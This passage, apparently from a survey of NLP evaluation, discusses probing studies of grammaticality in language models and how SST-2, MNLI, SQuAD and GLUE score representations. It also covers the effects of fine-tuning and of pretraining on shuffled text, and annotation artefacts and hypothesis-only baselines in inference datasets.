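Li and Kim also tested whether the probe was only detecting improbable sentences. They fitted it to ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth, so that the ungrammatical sentences were the more probable ones. Accuracy fell by at most about three points. The probe also still worked after they projected the directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties out of $\theta$, but it stopped working when they projected out the average direction of other grammaticality probes. Probes found no signal on the word just before an error, where the sentence could still turn out grammatical.

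These controls are strong evidence that the vectors encode grammaticality as something distinct from probability, but not that the models use it, because neither study intervened on a model. The comparison with sentence probabilities can't show whether they use it either. All the models in both studies read from left to right, so the vector at the final full stop can affect only the text after it, and the probability of the sentence is already fixed by then. A test of use would have to change that vector along the grammaticality direction and look at how the model continues, or make the same change at an earlier word and look at the rest of the sentence.

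### When a vector represents a property

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out what such a test would have to show in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She proposed three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property, in the sense of standing for it:

- **Information:** its activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
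- **Misrepresentation:** its activity can get the property wrong, and the model then behaves as if the wrong value were true.

A probe provides evidence about the first criterion, and a deletion provides evidence about the second. The third is the most demanding. A deletion can lower accuracy for many reasons, including accidental damage to other information in the vector. But if a researcher changes a vector from "singular subject" to "plural subject" and the model switches from "is" to "are", accidental damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce exactly the predicted error.

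Some studies have altered a model's representations to see whether its predictions change. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered the information about relative clauses in a model's vectors, instead of deleting it, and found that this affected the model's agreement predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà pushed a few of Gemma 2B's components' activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, which flipped the grammatical number of the predicted verb. But Agarwal and colleagues point to work by Tucker and colleagues in which such effects were not consistent across different models and probes.

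In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of the 147 studies with probes, 85% report recovering syntactic information, but only 19% of studies intervene on the model. The reviewers caution that researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

The 85% is also less impressive when compared with the behavioural results. Models do clearly better on agreement than on negation when researchers score their output, but probing studies succeed about equally often on all the phenomena. If probe results reflected how well models use each kind of syntax, they should differ in the same way.

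## How SST-2, MNLI and SQuAD score a representation

A benchmark score depends on the pretrained vectors, on how people wrote and labelled the test items, and on the network that researchers put on top of the encoder. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder.

### SST-2: sentiment in film reviews

SST-2 comes from 10,662 snippets of film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. The original collection labelled each snippet with the verdict of the whole review, so an unfavourable remark from a favourable review counted as positive. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) replaced these labels with ratings of the text itself. They parsed the snippets automatically into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three crowd workers rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. The phrases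 appeared in random order so that the text following a phrase would not influence its rating.

The two-class version excludes neutral sentences and has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The metric is accuracy. In one example, a reviewer admits that a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but finds "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The sentence is labelled positive, although it has about as many unfavourable words as favourable ones. To classify it correctly for the right reason, a model has to give more weight to what follows "but".

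Few test sentences are this difficult. Only 131 of the 2,210 sentences in the full test set, which includes neutral ones, join two phrases of different sentiment with "but" in this way. A classifier that averaged word vectors, ignoring word order, scored 80.1% on the two-class test. The paper's best network, which combined words along the parse tree, scored 85.4%.

The version of SST-2 that researchers usually fine-tune on has 67,000 training items, almost ten times the number of full training sentences. Most items must therefore be phrases, so a model also learns the sentiment of many individual parts of sentences.

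### MNLI: one hypothesis per label

The premises in SNLI, an earlier inference corpus, all came from image captions, which are short and describe visible scenes. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. They showed each premise to one of 387 crowd workers, who wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction).

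Each label in MNLI's training data is the one a worker was trying to write a sentence to fit, and nobody else checked it. For the development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the correct answer is the label chosen by at least three of the five workers. All five chose the same label for 58.2% of the pairs. Standard evaluations leave out the 1.8% of pairs for which no label had a majority.

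One MNLI example pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The correct label is neutral, because a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products but may not be especially fond of cheese. One of the four checkers chose entailment. The grammar poses little difficulty, but choosing the right label requires knowing what "lacto-vegetarian" means and separating what follows from the premise from what is merely likely.

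MNLI has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing. The training pairs come from only five of the ten genres. Half the test pairs come from those five (the "matched" set) and half from the other five (the "mismatched" set). The metric is accuracy, and always giving the most common label scores 36.5% on the matched set.

### SQuAD: answers marked in a paragraph

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the first version of SQuAD from 536 articles, sampled from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers encouraged them to phrase the questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting. This produced 107,785 questions. At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets, so these questions usually have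 several reference answers.

One SQuAD paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to recognise that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location. SQuAD has two metrics, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so "under gravity" would score 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts.

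Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a system can pick the most likely-looking words without checking that they answer the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. The workers who wrote these questions had to refer to things in the paragraph and make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

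In the second version of SQuAD, a system gets full marks on an unanswerable question for giving no answer and zero for any other response. Just under half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that never answers has an F1 of 48.9. The best system Rajpurkar and his co-authors tried had an F1 of 85.8 on the first version and 66.3 on the second. About half of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched decoys the workers had planted. In a sample of 100 questions labelled unanswerable, seven had answers.

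### What goes on top of the encoder

BERT handles all three tasks with almost no new machinery. A separator token divides the premise from the hypothesis, or the question from the paragraph. For SST-2 and MNLI, Devlin and colleagues took the last-layer vector $C$ of the special token at the start of the input and computed

$$P(\text{label})=\operatorname{softmax}(WC)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per label. The smaller BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so $W$ adds 1,536 weights for SST-2's two labels and 2,304 for MNLI's three.

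For SQuAD, the new weights are two vectors, $S$ for the start of an answer and $E$ for the end. If $T_i$ is the last-layer vector of token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i^{\text{start}}=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

and the end has a formula of the same form with $E$. The model then chooses the span from $i$ to $j$ with the highest value of $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, where $j$ can't come before $i$. Suppose, for example, that "falls", "under" and "gravity" have start scores of 1, 3 and 4 and end scores of 0, 1 and 5. "Gravity" gets 4 + 5 = 9 and "under gravity" gets 3 + 5 = 8, so the model answers "gravity".

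For SQuAD 2.0, the special token also represents "no answer", which is scored as $S\cdot C+E\cdot C$. The model answers with a span only if the best span's score exceeds this one by more than a margin $\tau$. Devlin and colleagues chose the $\tau$ that gave the highest F1 on the development set, so the benchmark result depends partly on a threshold that is not part of the vectors.

The new layers are tiny compared with the 110 million weights of the smaller BERT. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights too, so the small size of the new layers doesn't show that a score comes almost entirely from pretraining.

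### GLUE and BERT's original scores

SST-2 and MNLI are best known as parts of GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets. They included some tasks with very little training data to reward models whose knowledge carries over from one task to another. Besides SST-2 and MNLI, GLUE covers grammatical acceptability, paraphrase, similarity of meaning and several more kinds of inference. It also includes a converted version of SQuAD, in which the model has to tell whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question.

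A research team uploads its model's predictions, and the GLUE website computes a score for each task, averaging the two metrics if a task has two. The overall score is the average of the nine task scores, regardless of test set size. The smallest task, a pronoun test called WNLI, has 146 test items, so one more correct answer raises the overall score by about 0.08 points. The same gain on MNLI would take about 137 more correct answers. None of Wang and colleagues' baselines did better on WNLI than always giving the most common label, and Devlin and colleagues left the task out of their average.

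The table gives accuracies from the period when BERT came out. They are now of historical interest only.

| System | SST-2 | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | about 50 | 36.5 | 35.6 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 80.0 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| Recurrent network with ELMo | 90.2 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT | 91.3 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Smaller BERT | 93.5 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Larger BERT | 94.9 | 86.7 | 85.9 |

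The larger BERT model scored 80.5 on GLUE as a whole, while GPT scored 72.8. The larger BERT also reached an F1 of 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, about five points above the best earlier system.

The row for averaged GloVe vectors is a rough lexical baseline. On SST-2, these vectors achieve two thirds of the larger BERT's improvement over guessing. On MNLI they achieve about two fifths, though another model that ignored word order scored 64.8% in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which would raise the share to more than half. A two-point gain on SST-2 therefore comes from a fairly small set of sentences whose sentiment can't be determined from word choice alone.

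Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, each tagged with the phenomenon it tests, such as double negation. They scored it with a correlation, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The recurrent network with ELMo, which got 76.9% on MNLI, scored 28. Most models did relatively well on universal quantifiers, apparently because a word like "all" was often a sufficient clue. The two scores are compatible because the set deliberately over-represents difficult phenomena, but the diagnostic score shows that an ordinary MNLI score reflects little of that difficulty.

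### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Freezing the encoder seems to be a direct way to measure how much of a score comes from pretraining. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders on seven tasks. The smaller BERT scored 93.0 frozen and 93.5 fine-tuned on SST-2, and 84.6 in both settings on MNLI.

However, as in Devlin and colleagues' comparison on names in news text, the frozen encoder had a much larger trained network on top than the fine-tuned BERT, which had only the output layer described above. The frozen encoder fed a weighted sum of all its layers into this network, which for MNLI was ESIM, a model designed to compare two sentences. ESIM had scored 72.3% on the matched set in Williams and colleagues' experiments, before contextual vectors such as BERT's existed. If the two implementations are comparable, frozen BERT vectors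 raised that score by about 12 points, so pretraining contributed substantially but accounted for much less than the whole score.

A frozen BERT with only an output layer on top can do very badly, as it did on the Quoref questions. Devlin and colleagues warn that the special token's vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until it is fine-tuned. In pretraining, that vector was used only to help predict whether one stretch of text followed another. A low score from it is therefore a poor measure of what the other vectors encode.

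The gap between frozen and fine-tuned scores also depends on the task and the encoder. Fine-tuning raised BERT's score from 78.1 to 84.8 on paraphrases from news text and from 82.9 to 87.1 on sentence similarity. Peters and colleagues think this is because BERT's pretraining on pairs of text resembles these tasks. For ELMo, fine-tuning lowered the MNLI score from 79.6 to 76.4, probably because a recurrent network that reads one word at a time is hard to adapt to comparing two sentences, which ESIM did better. Treating the frozen score as the share of ELMo's ability that pretraining supplied would make little sense here, because that share would exceed 100%.

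Peters and colleagues also tried to measure directly how much information the vectors contain about the benchmark labels. They estimated the mutual information between the average vector at each layer and the label, and got almost zero for nearly every layer of the pretrained BERT, but much more after fine-tuning. The estimates for the pretrained model are hard to believe, because a logistic regression on the same averages predicted sentiment increasingly well towards the last layers, which would be impossible if they contained no information about it. The estimator seems to measure how accessible the information is, and fine-tuning appears to make it more accessible, since the regression improved at every layer too.

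### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a score obtained afterward describes the changed encoder, not the pretrained one. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) concerns the effects of this change. Training on a task might add grammatical information to the vectors, leave it unchanged or overwrite it.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI and on SQuAD, then froze it and ran the edge probing suite. The table shows F1 before fine-tuning, the gap between BERT and its lexical baseline, and the change after each kind of fine-tuning.

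| Probing task | BERT | Gap to lexical baseline | After MNLI | After SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | 24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | 15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | 6.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | 13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | 5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | 6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
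| Relations | 79.5 | 20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't make BERT forget its linguistic knowledge, and that the changes are about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points either way. This is fair for MNLI, except on constituents, but too generous for SQuAD, where the score on semantic roles fell by 2.9 points. That loss is four times the variation between runs and about a fifth of what BERT's context had added to word identity. No score improved noticeably, so these probes didn't detect better syntax in BERT after it was fine-tuned on MNLI's 393,000 inference pairs.

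To see where the encoder changed, they computed the similarity between the vectors of every pair among 5,000 tokens, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1 if fine-tuning has left the pattern intact. After MNLI, it was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. After SQuAD, the similarities stayed much like the original model's up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing changed the encoder from layer 4 or 5 upwards and raised the constituents score by 4.4 points, so fine-tuning can reorganise the syntax in BERT's vectors when that improves performance on the task.

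Freezing part of the network gave similar results. MNLI accuracy barely fell as long as the last two layers could still change, and SQuAD needed about four. Merchant and colleagues also removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning and report that three layers were enough for comparable performance on MNLI and five on SQuAD, though elsewhere in the paper they give six for both. "Comparable" is probably meant loosely, since a separate BERT that Devlin and colleagues pretrained with only three layers scored 77.9% on MNLI, against 84.4% for the twelve-layer model.

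Fine-tuning changed the vectors much more for text from the task than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The edge probing sentences don't come from MNLI or SQuAD, so the probes measured what information remained in text that fine-tuning affects less. More grammatical information may have become hard to extract from the MNLI pairs than from the probing sentences.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger effects with linear probes on whole sentences. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer) on SST-2 and on CoLA, the acceptability task in GLUE. They probed either the first token's vector or the average of all the vectors. One of their probing tasks was to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. The table gives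 the change in accuracy on this task, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Encoder | CoLA: first token | CoLA: average | SST-2: first token | SST-2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Judging acceptability requires attention to word order and judging sentiment mostly doesn't, but this difference may not explain the pattern. The gains from CoLA nearly vanish when the probe is given the average, and the fine-tuned first token was seldom much better than the average from the model before fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mainly caused the first token to collect information already present in the other tokens. In RoBERTa, the first token's attention did spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers, and it spread much less when they fine-tuned on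 the average.

The losses from fine-tuning on SST-2 appear with both ways of extracting the sentence representation, so they are harder to attribute to the choice of method. Fine-tuning on SST-2 also damaged the models' ability to predict missing words more than fine-tuning on CoLA did. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information is gone or whether a linear probe just can't recover it.

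The losses Mosbach and colleagues found don't necessarily contradict the small ones Merchant and colleagues found. The standard edge probe uses every layer, so it may recover information from the lower layers that the upper layers have lost. Mosbach and colleagues tested each layer separately and found most of the change in the upper half.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) reports that, on five tasks, fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the original arrangement of the points. This would explain why an output layer with a few thousand weights can separate the labels easily, while a probe trained for another property can still recover most of the information about that property.

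### Pretraining on shuffled text

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports that models pretrained on sentences with their words shuffled to various degrees did nearly as well on GLUE, after fine-tuning, as models pretrained on normal sentences. The paper concludes that BERT-style pretraining most likely succeeds mainly because models learn complex statistics about which words occur together, which give fine-tuning a good start, and not because they rediscover the steps of a classical NLP pipeline.

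This is a problem for anyone who takes a GLUE score as evidence of syntax. However, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, probed models pretrained on shuffled text and found that they retained information about the original word order. Some of this information can survive if whole words are shuffled before they are split into smaller pieces. The pieces of a rare word then stay side by side in the right order, and a network can learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

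Shuffling the pieces themselves removes that source of information about order, but Ravishankar and colleagues still found traces of order. They attribute these to a link between sentence length and how often particular words occur. A token in position 40 can only come from a long sentence, so even in scrambled text its position is a slight clue to which words to expect.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that scrambling the input words lowered models' scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, so these models did depend on word order. But most of the loss disappeared when a pretrained language model first rearranged the scrambled words into the order it judged most likely. The words in a typical English sentence therefore largely determine their own order, and a model that has the words gains little from also having their sequence.

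That result limits what GLUE can show about syntax, but it doesn't mean that a model could do without syntax. The language model that restored the word order had learned it from normal text. A model pretrained on shuffled text can also learn some of what it missed when it is fine-tuned on sentences in their normal order. Ravishankar and colleagues found that fine-tuning often doesn't teach enough about word order for a variety of language-understanding tasks outside GLUE. The good GLUE scores of models pretrained on shuffled text are therefore better evidence about GLUE than about what pretraining normally teaches.

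## Annotation artefacts in language-inference data

Crowd workers for SNLI and MNLI wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. People who repeat this task fall into habits, and a habit tied to one label makes that label easier to predict. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts.

One of their SNLI examples has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the entailed sentence, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out the people's sex and gives a less exact number. The neutral sentence, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. The contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", uses "not", which is an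 easy way to make a true sentence false.

The SNLI instructions may have encouraged such habits. They included a premise about two dogs running through a field. The example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailed sentences, and purpose clauses became typical of neutral ones.

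### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal by training a text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. This hypothesis-only baseline can't perform inference, because it isn't given the premise.

| Accuracy | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
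| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

PMI is zero if the word occurs with the label as often as chance predicts, and positive if it occurs more often. Raw PMI exaggerates the associations of rare words, since a word that occurs only once is always perfectly associated with one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The table shows the effect on three SNLI words, using counts from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), with each label assumed to make up a third of the data.

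| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with that label | PMI | PMI with 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.05 |

For "sleeping", the plain PMI is $\log_2(0.88/0.33)$, or about 1.40. "Nobody" and "opposing" tie for the highest PMI without the added counts, but including them lowers the PMI of "opposing" to almost zero because the word occurs only five times.

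The words with the highest PMI suggest how workers wrote the hypotheses. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity in a photograph, and "cat" contradicts a caption about a dog. Neutral sentences often contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", or the word "because". Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some of the entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

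The classifier's accuracy comes from many small clues, including phrases, and no single word accounts for much of the data. None of the five words most closely associated with contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MNLI's. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that 85.2% of SNLI or MNLI hypotheses containing the phrase "video games" were contradictions.

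### Full models on the hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. They tested ESIM, DAM and DIIN, which were trained on complete sentence pairs and compare the two sentences word by word.

| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MNLI matched: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
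| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Researchers have concluded that language-inference models rely heavily on annotation artefacts. Pretraining narrowed the gap between scores on the hard items and on the whole test set, but did not close it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, BERT scored 80.3 on the hard items and 90.5 on the whole test set, while RoBERTa scored 82.7 and 91.7.

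However, part of this gap may not be due to artefacts. The correct label in these test sets is the one most annotators chose, which sometimes differs from the label the worker was writing for. For example, a worker aiming for a contradiction may have used "not", but if most annotators chose neutral, that word suggests the wrong label. Such disputed pairs should be more common among the hard items, and they would be difficult even for a model that ignored every artefact.

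Liu and colleagues also built a stricter hard set of items in which every strong word pattern points to the wrong label. BERT scored 71.2 on these, and 98.2 on items in which all the patterns point to the right label. Disputed labels could contribute to this 27-point gap too, but its size makes it likely that the patterns influence the model.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only version of InferSent, a recurrent network, on ten inference datasets. In two, people had written the hypotheses to fit a label. In five, researchers had assembled the pairs automatically and people had only labelled them. The other three were converted from datasets made for other tasks.

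| Origin | Dataset | Pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a label | SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| | MNLI mismatched | 425,000 | 35.2 | 55.2 |
| Labelled only | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| | Add-one | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Converted | Proto-roles | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
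| | FrameNet+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| | Pronouns | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beats always guessing the most common label by 35 and 20 points on the two datasets where people wrote sentences to fit a given label, but by at most 7 points on those where people only labelled existing sentences. This fits the explanation based on writing habits, because people who only label a sentence cannot add words such as "not" to it. In MPE, even the words most typical of a label usually occurred with it only 50 to 67% of the time.

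Conversion can create clues of a different kind. Each FrameNet+ hypothesis is a sentence with one word replaced by a supposed paraphrase, and bad paraphrases often produce bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. In the proto-role data, where the gain is 21 points, the classifier mostly seems to have used facts about the world. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the same statement about a campaign. Poliak and colleagues are reluctant to call this the same kind of flaw, since background knowledge is part of understanding a sentence.

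The four datasets where the classifier gained nothing are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. It may have had too little data to learn the clues, so its failure doesn't show that they are absent. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) give evidence that SICK does contain clues. They trained one hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and another on MNLI, then tested both on other datasets, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scored above 0.6 on SICK. On JOCI, the SNLI classifier was close to guessing and the MNLI classifier scored 0.46, so clues that help on MNLI were slightly misleading there.

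### Should a single word ever predict a label?

PMI ranks words by how strongly they predict a label, but does not determine which of these associations are illegitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict answer. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

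$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5\quad\text{for every feature }x_i$$

Gardner and colleagues count any word that predicts a label as an artefact, including "amazing" in a favourable film review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and works out what the whole sentence means. Gardner and colleagues accept that the association is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews, but they claim that a test of language understanding has to remove it.

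They also explain why real datasets fall short of this standard. In their model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source, but discards a proportion $r_i$ of those in which word $i$ occurs with the less expected label. Among the examples that contain the word, the expected label then has a probability of

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

If people discard a fifth of the unexpected cases, this is $1/1.8$, or 0.556. To test whether an observed share $\hat p$ differs from the unbiased share $p_0$ in $n$ occurrences, they compute

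$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If a word occurs 100 times, a share of 0.556 gives a $z$ of 1.1, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, the same share gives 11.1, well above the threshold of about 5 for testing SNLI's 28,000 words at once. The bias is the same in both cases, so collecting more data in the same way leaves an artefact just as strong while making it easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

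This test picks out frequent words with a mild skew, which PMI ranks low. The two strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to". To check whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher, depending on the label, with the 50 words most skewed toward it than with the 50 least skewed. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

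Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset does either too little or too much. Suppose a training set consists of "very good" and "not bad", both positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can still memorise the four pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misclassify "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, then triples, and so on. Once every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the dataset contains nothing a model can learn from.

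They also doubt that balance is desirable. Most texts leave a great deal unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, for example, that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn these assumptions.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition fails to distinguish two kinds of association. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict favourable reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the association with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense and likely to fail with reviewers who dislike pizza. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that, for every word to be uninformative, reviewers must praise and criticise each food equally often and use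 negation in exactly half of their favourable sentences and exactly half of their unfavourable ones. Hardly any natural collection of text would meet these conditions.

By the causal definition, however, the best-known artefact, "not", is no more spurious than "amazing", because adding "not" to a hypothesis usually changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that help determine it, and argues that the latter are more common in language tasks. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful associations requires knowledge of the task.

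In inference data, one sentence alone should reveal little about the label, because the label describes a relation between two sentences. The exception is a hypothesis that can be judged from general knowledge. This standard follows from the task and is easier to defend than either definition. A dataset can meet it without balancing every word in the language.

### What a hypothesis-only test can't show

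A low hypothesis-only score doesn't clear a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with an artificial example. They put one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
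| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone predicts the label. A model that sees both sentences can learn the nine combinations of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%. In one example that the model got right only after the noun was added, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". In the training data, children in captions that end with "camera" are often smiling at it. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun seems useless to a human reader, though someone who knew that the text was a photo caption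 might make the same guess.

Dataset builders still treat the hypothesis-only test as proof that their data are free of artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces inference data about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29% for two models with 27 billion parameters. Because random guessing would score 33.3%, it concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But the test would miss clues that lie in the combination of premise and hypothesis. Scores that far below chance also suggest that the models gave the same answer to most items, as one would expect of models that had never trained on the dataset's hypotheses and so could not have learned their quirks.

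A high hypothesis-only score also does not show that models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote the premises of SNLI items by hand to change the correct label. They chose items that a RoBERTa model had solved from the hypothesis alone, or that a simple word-counting model had solved. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. In the new premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara.

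A RoBERTa model trained on complete pairs labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten items correctly. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of them wrong, so RoBERTa does use the premise. But its accuracy was 91% on the ordinary test set, and only 42% on the 50 rewritten items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. That sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that details typical of neutral hypotheses still bias the model towards answering neutral, even when the premise confirms them.

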